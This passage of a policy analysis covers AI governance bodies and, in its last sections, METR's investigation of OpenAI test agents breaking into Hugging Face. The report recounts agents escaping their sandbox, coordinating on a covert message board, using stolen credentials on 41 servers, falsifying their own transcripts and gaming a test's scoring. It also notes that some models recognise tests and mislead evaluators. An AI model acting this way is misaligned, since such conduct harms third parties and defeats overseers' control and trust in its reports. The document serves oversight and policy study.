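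This approach has two advantages over the one governments adopted. A report backed by 27 governments is harder to dismiss than one backed by none. The approach would also divide the work among 75 to 100 experts, whereas the UN panel's 40 members have other jobs and must cover everything from chatbots in schools to loss of control over AI.

But in one respect the Oxford design gives politicians more power than the IPCC does. Oweke writes that climate experts remain responsible for the integrity of their scientific conclusions, whereas on the Oxford council, 27 states could overrule the experts. That might not matter for a paragraph on vocational training, but governments would most want to rewrite the passages on loss of control or surveillance.

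Morse and colleagues wanted working groups to publish urgent reports as preliminary drafts on their own authority, with states voting only on the annual report, so the council would not have slowed down a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. If the Assembly changes the panel's terms in its 2027–28 session, the UN could add a council for the annual report and keep fast briefs.

### The preliminary report

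In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel's central warning, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, they rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. These gains show rapid progress, but such high scores make the tests less useful for comparing the leading models. The members reported that some models can recognise a test and mislead the people running it.

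Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the results that companies choose to share. The panel wrote that without independent testing of the kind drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It found no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and it found growing evidence that some agents already fail to do so.

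Few countries can do much about this. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 percent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 percent. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Even most advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up.

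The panel also looked at health care and jobs. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness, and it worked because a network of clinics was already there to treat patients. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel took this difference as evidence that institutions influence how AI affects workers. An equally plausible explanation is that the effect hasn't reached Denmark yet.

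The panel's report contained little about loss of control that was not already in Bengio's earlier safety report. But it brought the same warnings to governments that had taken no part in that project, and its material on languages, jobs and health gave them a reason to read it.

The panel made no formal recommendations. Bengio told reporters that recommendations would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Ressa hoped that the report would bring governments "together to the same reality". The report still contains some advice. For instance, the members wrote that "proactive investment is needed" for languages and cultures that AI systems serve badly. Hardly any government would object to that, which may be why it stayed in. The members were more careful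 about whether to license frontier models, a question that divides governments.

### Reception in Geneva

The co-chairs presented the report to the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Brookings, the EU's representative said that governments needed independent science they could trust, and cautioned them against a race to the bottom. The United States took part at working level, which was more involvement than its February vote had suggested.

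Two weeks later, several participants in a private discussion that Brookings helped to organise thought the report had given the UN a way to talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building, the subject that governments had ranked first before the meeting. More than one saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would come next.

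Broadening the conversation among diplomats was an achievement, given that China's representative had asked in February for capacity-building to be the panel's "core issue". But it is an early step, and nobody at the Brookings discussion pointed to a government that had changed a policy because of the report. The panel has another chance in May 2027, when its next annual report goes to the second Dialogue in New York.

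### A brief on the Hugging Face break-in

The panel had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work, but it assessed the break-in first. The members published that assessment on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on other organizations' work rather than investigating the break-in itself. Its page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists its sources as disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation that the independent evaluator METR published in August, and wider research. The panel could therefore work quickly only because METR had already published its investigation. If OpenAI had kept quiet and admitted no outside investigators, the panel would have had no power to find out what happened.

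The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) sets out two lessons. The immediate lesson was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Stopping these agents did not show that people could stop more capable ones, because a safeguard designed today may fail against an agent that understands it and plans around it.

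Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to require three things: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents did break into real computers, but OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks at the time, so the episode is weaker evidence about how an agent would behave on an unrelated task such as bookkeeping.

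The panel kept its evidence about the break-in separate from its discussion of how the same mechanisms could cause worse harm in more capable agents. It noted that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others think them highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it did not treat its own uncertainty as a sign of safety. One incident could not responsibly support much stronger conclusions.

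The publicity was less careful. The press release stated that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a large claim to base on a case where someone had skipped basic precautions. The UN's news service then reported that "current firewalls" were unravelling and that the panel had called for stronger safeguards, in a story that Global Issues carried as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but makes no recommendations. However, panel member Qinghua Lu said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which a reporter could reasonably take as such a call.

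The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates on the same page and keep the earlier versions available. Oweke warns that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Publishing early and correcting in public is a sensible response, provided the panel makes the corrections. But presidents and reporters who read the brief at all tend to read the first version, and few will return to read a corrected one.

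Two months is very fast for the UN, and it was fast enough for the leaders' meetings in September. Bengio also attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the brief appeared. But two months would be too slow for warning other developers that their own test environments might have the same flaw. The panel has no role in sending such warnings, though it did observe that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

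### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (October 2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue that the panel blamed AI agents for OpenAI's conduct. They think the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. They call this a familiar failure of secure design and oversight.

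Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel wrote that "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which leaves out the people who gave the agents access to Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. The panel also compared the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in human psychology. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the prompt, and that nobody should read intentions into it.

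The panel had anticipated part of this criticism. In a passage the critics quote, the members explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", including the access a company grants and the controls it sets up. They also discussed civil liability, which lets injured people sue for damages, as "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity on those responsible". They thought it would be difficult to apply to advanced AI because a court would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and because the losses might be too large for a single firm to pay.

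The brief acknowledged corporate responsibility, so the charge that the panel ignored it goes too far. The critics' complaint about emphasis is fairer. They found that, after these acknowledgements, the brief dealt mostly with alignment, technical controls and the agents' behaviour.

When a developer builds agents that pursue a goal in ways it did not want, alignment researchers call the result misalignment and Tucker and colleagues call it bad engineering, though both descriptions can be true of the same event. They disagree in substance about whether known methods are enough. If ordinary security would have contained the agents and will also contain their successors, governments mainly need to make companies use it, and liability is a good way to do that. But if more capable agents can find holes that competent engineers miss, companies could fear being sued and still not know how to prevent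 an incident. A single incident in which basic precautions were missing cannot settle this, because it does not show whether better precautions would have worked.

Tucker and colleagues make a good practical case for liability, since a government can act on it without first deciding whether extinction is plausible. The panel could not have endorsed liability, because the Assembly forbade it to prescribe policy, but it could have described the company's decisions in as much detail as the agents' conduct.

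The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio had made a similar point about the preliminary report in July. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces how official definitions of AI have changed. In 2019 the OECD described systems that work towards "human-defined objectives". In 2026 the panel described systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or the people who set them. Yet one sentence in the same report attributes harm primarily to decisions about design and deployment.

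Salvaggio's best example comes from the IPCC, whose scientists say in every report that human activity is warming the planet. Nobody thinks this finding about causes breaks the rule against prescribing policy. On the same basis, the AI panel could identify which company decisions led to a break-in, if it could find out what those decisions were.

### Who pays the members?

The panel's value depends on readers believing that nobody has bought or pressured its members. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers had no way to check this. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the complaint did not come from someone who wanted the panel to fail.

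The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. (Omidyar Network has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the complaint.) Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. They also found no account of how the panel chose its topics or handled disagreement among members, although recording disagreement is part of its job. The members warned that developers test their own products, but then relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

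The secretariat is also contentious. According to Oweke, member states did not want to entrust it to the UN's technology office, which has its own policy aims, and preferred to draw on agencies across the UN. The press release of 21 September says that office and its head coordinate the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. It also says that they do not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. That may well be true, but staff can still influence a busy committee by organising its meetings and preparing its papers.

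Rich and poor countries had agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Some of these firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. The Assembly's limit of two members per employer stops one company from packing the panel, but does not limit how many members come from the industry as a whole.

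Companies know the most about frontier AI, which is the usual reason given for including their employees on the panel. But an employee on a UN panel is probably not free to reveal what an employer has kept confidential. The other members would get that person's general expertise, which many academics also have, but would still not see the company's unpublished test results. Morse and colleagues proposed a better arrangement. It would have barred current employees of companies and governments from the committee that writes the annual report, allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group, and set up a separate council where companies could tell the experts about new developments.

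Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but they might be able to soften a sentence if the panel works by consensus. Outsiders cannot tell how likely that is without published rules on how the panel settles disagreements. The British representative asked for such rules on the day the members were appointed.

A different conflict emerged four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, and a brief that accuses OpenAI's agents of cheating and concealment seems unlikely to please the company's backers. But some critics suspect that warnings about uncontrollable AI help the industry by advertising how powerful its products are, so they would not accept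 an alarming brief as proof of independence.

Other scientific bodies have routine procedures for handling conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interests, the World Health Organization discloses its advisers' interests before meetings and in reports, and an IPCC committee reviews confidential disclosure forms. The resolution requires the UN panel's members to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms, so the UN should have their declarations on file. It could publish them without another General Assembly vote.

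## The Frontier Model Forum and information sharing between companies

AI companies usually learn about the dangers of their models before any scientific panel does. If one company finds a trick that makes its model help with a cyberattack, the same trick may work on its competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which six large American developers can warn one another about these dangers.

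### Six members and a director

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a member doesn't need the best model in the world. No Chinese developer is a member. xAI and Nvidia aren't members either, although *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that both signed the White House accord on voluntary safety measures.

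Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board of their representatives, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum is legally an American business association but says it does not lobby. The founders originally promised in *Our purpose* to create an advisory board of people from a variety of backgrounds as well, but *Our mission* describes only the director and the members' board. Outside advisers could have asked the companies difficult questions, though without the power to overrule them.

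The Forum also writes guidance and supports research. Its latest joint product is a scoring system for jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score how much dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the system and invites comments until 21 December 2026. A common scale helps a company that is warned about many jailbreaks decide which to fix first.

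### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing information. It is voluntary, and at first only members could receive anything, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or training data that someone has tampered with;
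- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and who might be behind them;
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Recipients of shared information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company could therefore train its model to resist a jailbreak that a rival had reported, but could not use the report to build a better product. This restriction is probably hard to enforce, because the same engineers may work on both safety and product development.

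The full agreement is not public. A commenter on an online forum wrote in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that they could not find out whether or how the companies would enforce it. The commenter still thought a private channel might help, because a company's lawyers would probably be more willing to approve sending sensitive research to five competitors than publishing it.

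By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the Forum's information-sharing channel to prepare guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which a biologist or security engineer might ask for legitimate reasons but a criminal might use to cause harm. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers.

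In May the Frontier Model Forum reported that the first year had produced "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it gave no examples that outsiders could check. The Forum could publish how many warnings members sent, how long they took and how many led to a fix, and none of those numbers would help an attacker.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum's information-sharing channel to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The copying method, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The companies have an obvious commercial interest in stopping it. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a US House subcommittee that it was also a safety problem, because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its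 safeguards.

Both can be true, but this is the easiest kind of warning to send because the culprit is an outsider and nobody has to admit a mistake. In its first trials, which were easy in the same way, the Forum alerted researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's published reports on malicious users.

A company warning its rivals about a failure in its own unreleased model would be more impressive, but no public document shows that this has happened. The list of updates in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* ends in May 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI used the channel to warn the other five companies after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

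Rival companies can also share information without the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models directly, and The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found one OpenAI model, o3, better aligned than its own. It is a good sign that Anthropic published this result, though publishing a slightly disappointing test score harms a company much less than admitting that its product is dangerous.

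### When silence pays

Suppose five companies' models share a flaw, and each company, searching independently, has a 20 percent chance of finding it before criminals do. The chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 67 percent. If any company that finds the flaw tells the others, each company's chance of learning about it rises from 20 percent to about 67 percent.

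Suppose that criminals who exploit the flaw will cost each unprotected company $100 million. A promise of warnings from the other four raises a company's chance of protection by 47 percentage points, which is worth about $47 million. All five should therefore be glad to agree to share warnings before anyone starts looking for the flaw.

The calculation changes once a company has found the flaw. It can fix its own model, so warnings from the others are no longer any use to it in this case. Telling them might affect it like this:

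| What happens if the finder tells the others | Gain or loss to the finder |
|---|---|
| Customers hear that its model was unsafe | −$5 million |
| The warning becomes evidence in a lawsuit | −$10 million |
| Rivals avoid a costly failure and catch up | −$15 million |
| Fewer accidents elsewhere turn the public against the whole industry | +$10 million |
| Total | −$20 million |

The company that finds the flaw saves $20 million by staying silent. If nobody else warns them, the other four companies are left with expected losses of $320 million, because each has an 80 percent chance of having missed the flaw. These figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. The company that finds a flaw bears most of the costs of a warning, while other companies get most of the benefits.

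Companies have more reason to share warnings when they expect to need one another again. If the group expelled any company it caught hiding a flaw, that company would lose $47 million worth of warnings about the next flaw. It would also save about $4 million, because it would no longer face a 20 percent chance of having to send a $20 million warning itself. With one more flaw to come, hiding a flaw would be profitable only if the chance of being caught were below about 46 percent. With three more to come, the chance would have to be below about 15 percent.

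Even 15 percent may be optimistic, because a company that quietly fixes a flaw leaves little for its rivals to notice. The Forum's agreement is also voluntary, so a member apparently doesn't break it by saying nothing.

The 67 percent is probably too high as well. The leading developers use similar methods and hire from one another, so they are likely to miss some of the same flaws. If all five always found or missed a flaw together, sharing would add nothing. A group gains more from members who look in different places, which is a good reason to admit smaller companies and outside researchers.

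### How banks exchange warnings

Banks had to work out how to share information with each other decades before AI companies did. In 1998 the US government encouraged each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), and the financial sector opened one in 1999. Electricity companies, hospitals and others have their own.

A bank that notices a new attack reports it to the centre's analysts. They check the report, compare it with others and can remove the bank's name before alerting the other members. The sender also limits how far the information can be shared, usually with a colour code called the Traffic Light Protocol. Red information stays with the individuals who receive it. Amber information may go to people in the recipient's organisation, and sometimes its clients, who need it to protect themselves. Green information may circulate in the wider security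 community, and anyone may publish information marked clear.

These arrangements reduce several of the problems in the example. A bank that reports anonymously risks less embarrassment, and the colour code makes a warning less likely to reach a journalist or an attacker. The analysts can also connect two reports whose senders would never have spoken to each other.

Like an ISAC, the Forum passes information through a central organisation, restricts how members use it, and has legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential. Meserole told Congress that the Forum's channel complements the ISACs. But anonymity is much harder to provide in the Forum. In an ISAC with several thousand banks, an unsigned warning could have come from almost any of them, whereas a Forum member that receives one has only five possible sources to consider and probably knows their models well.

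AI companies and banks also share different kinds of information. Banks mostly warn one another about criminals, and they don't compete on their defences against crime. An AI company's warning may be about its main product. If the company reports that an unreleased model can find serious software flaws without help, its rivals learn both about a danger and how good the model is.

In the electricity industry, the same organisation runs the ISAC and enforces reliability standards on power companies, so a company might reasonably fear that a warning would lead to a fine. For this reason, the organisation keeps the ISAC's staff and information separate from its enforcement work. An AI body that both collected confidential warnings and punished unsafe developers would need a similar barrier.

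### Competition law and legal protection

American competition law, like European law, prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict competition, which exchanging technical warnings rarely does. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, partly because such information is very different from prices or business plans.

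AI warnings can come closer to violating antitrust law, because a detailed report on what a future model can do may also reveal when its developer plans to release it. That may be one reason the Forum's agreement has such narrow categories and a list of permitted uses. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for information about distillation. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered to the government.

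Congress answered many of these questions for ordinary cyberattacks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies that follow its rules can exchange technical signs of an attack, and defences against it, without violating antitrust law. The act also protects them from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts what they send the government from freedom-of-information requests. It lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress renewed it for a few months.

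A jailbreak might count as a sign of attack under the act, since it defeats a security control. Evidence that a model can help design a pathogen, or that it behaves differently when it sees no signs of monitoring, probably would not count. Congress could extend the protections to such findings. The extension should protect the warning but not the conduct behind it, so that someone injured by a model could still sue using other evidence, such as the developer's test records. Otherwise a company could reduce its risk of being sued by sharing a warning with its competitors.

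An antitrust exemption for sharing warnings would not let companies act on them together. If five developers learned that their next models were dangerous and agreed to delay them, they would be competitors agreeing to withhold products, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. They might defend the agreement successfully in court, but few lawyers would advise taking the risk. A government order to delay would avoid the problem.

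People also disagree about who should run the exchange. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed a dedicated AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels because building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. He is probably right about the speed, although he runs one of those channels. He also told the subcommittee that policymakers had been relatively unaware of how quickly AI's hacking abilities were improving. By then, the Forum had existed for nearly three years with a mandate to share information with governments.

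### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed about cryptography

An information hazard is a risk from true information spreading to people who can misuse it. For example, a description of a flaw helps engineers fix it but also helps criminals exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum has said that this kind of risk makes some of the tools it plans to distribute too sensitive to publish.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before the public, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

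The companies did not disclose which algorithms were affected, the methods they used, or the exact dates of their discoveries. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

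*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week that ended with the statement. On Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call, but according to a separate government statement that day, there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was.

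On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and was separate from Monday's research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. He would not name the algorithms. His agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, so its confirmation was a second opinion on the same finding.

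Withholding the details was reasonable because defenders could act without them. The remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards, which a bank can do without knowing exactly what is wrong with its old encryption. But a company usually has to see a jailbreak to block it, so private channels are more valuable for sharing jailbreaks.

Anthropic had been more open about attacks that put no one at risk. In July it published two other attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

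Secrecy also has drawbacks. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. The secrecy may also not last. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third could do the same, and according to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Attackers learn from even a vague announcement that there is something to find.

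There is no public evidence that the Forum had any role. The joint statement does not mention it, and neither do Caputo and colleagues or Martin. Members could have discussed the findings there, since the ability to attack widely used encryption fits the agreement's third category. But they did not need the Forum to reach the government because, as Meserole had told Congress, many developers already have their own voluntary channels to US agencies.

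The episode is encouraging, but it does not show that companies would be as open about their own failures. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had created the weaknesses, so they had little reason to fear lawsuits, and the discovery made their models look impressive. Most of the drawbacks of disclosure in the five-company example would not have applied here.

### Can companies discipline one another?

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them so that those rules serve the firms' interests. The Forum makes no binding rules, but it writes guidance, contributes to technical standards and submits comments to US agencies. Its members fund it and sit on its board. The Forum has no known power to fine or inspect its members or delay a model.

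The Frontier Model Forum's advice on incident reporting shows why critics worry about it. The Forum recommends defining reportable incidents precisely, with input from those who will have to report them. It warns that broad definitions would bury important reports among trivial ones, and that short deadlines could produce unreliable analysis. All of this may be correct, but companies that wanted to report less would ask for the same things, and an official with no independent experts would find it hard to tell sound advice from self-serving advice.

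In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a more ambitious body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then planned to go ahead without federal oversight.

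Their model was FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them, and expulsion is a serious penalty because the law generally requires brokers to belong. Nobody had said what powers the AI authority would have. Even with the same structure, it would lack FINRA's leverage if an AI company could leave whenever it disliked a decision and keep selling its models.

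Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed, under the White House accord, to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors will see things that the public cannot. But a company that hires its own auditor may prefer one that is easy to please, unless someone else sets the auditor's qualifications and reads the results.

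Defenders of company-run bodies make a strong argument that only the developers hold the information, so an exchange of warnings that excluded them would contain little. A regulator can demand test results, but it may not know which ones to ask for. Engineers who find a jailbreak can explain it to engineers at another company the next day, long before a government agency has assigned responsibility for it.

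That is a good reason to let companies run a warning system, but it doesn't follow that they should also decide what the public is entitled to know or when a model is too dangerous to release. The Forum treats voluntary sharing and mandatory incident reporting as separate tools, and it worries that companies will share less if warning a rival means they must also report to the government. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring companies to report serious failures whether or not they have told their competitors.

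## METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI invited METR, a donation-funded non-profit that tests frontier models, to study what the agents had done, although no law required it to allow an outside investigation. METR's report is probably the most detailed outside account of AI agents acting against their instructions, but OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential material.

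### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI runs many tests in sandboxes, virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. It did not intend the agents in these tests to contact one another or use the internet, but it let them fetch software from a shared store. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store on 12 May asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store's software.

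People at OpenAI noticed parts of this. One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents used the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which cleared the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not realise that the agents had been communicating on a large scale. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

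Agents had a new message board running by 8 July. Two days later one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. Between 11 and 13 July agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

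OpenAI discovered its role only because agents had also attacked OpenAI. An alarm on 19 July led staff to agents that had taken control of part of the company's research systems. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

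### Six days at OpenAI

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an outside analysis. They agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed.

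Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood arrived that evening for a two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and later about 200 more. It also gave them a copy of the message board. But OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so the investigators could not tell what was missing.

To find out, they took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of the agents that had written about the attack were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It invited them back for a third visit in mid-August and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. They ended up with about 1,300, which covered a little over 90 percent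 of the activity on the board.

The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, METR would have published its report without one of its most worrying discoveries.

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not query the unreleased model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, including for its own researchers. METR took no payment, as is its policy, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

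OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it commented on structure, emphasis and tone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators disclosed that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to return would not have to worry about losing the next invitation.

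The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The investigation therefore revealed much about what the agents wrote to one another but very little about why nobody stopped them in June.

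### What the agents did, and how sure METR is

METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. The evidence for them varies in strength.

| Finding | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the message board, checked against transcripts | Strong, though agents also used some smaller channels |
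| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI model's search of all 1,300 transcripts | Strong on the scale, less so on the exact number |
| At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records | An AI search and follow-up checks | Strong as a minimum; subtler cases could have escaped notice |
| Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task | AI searches of 10 to 30 transcripts, with quotations | Strong that it happened, weak on how often |
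| Most agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked | AI labels for 100 agents that joined in one hour | Tentative; the investigators did not check the labels in detail |

The motive matters because OpenAI (2026) described it differently in its first disclosure, writing that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. METR's AI tools labelled 97 of the 100 agents as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. When the tools had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scoring system for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 percent.

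These results do not rule out OpenAI's explanation. The two motives overlap, and METR found them hard to separate. The sample also came from the hour when the most agents joined, some hours after the attack had begun, so it may not represent the agents that started it. But METR has other evidence for its view. Agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours of setting up the board. In their reasoning, they predicted that the scoring system would reject an answer obtained by cheating, and they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate.

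The agents broke into another company to get around such a check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include one. They could have submitted the answers and passed.

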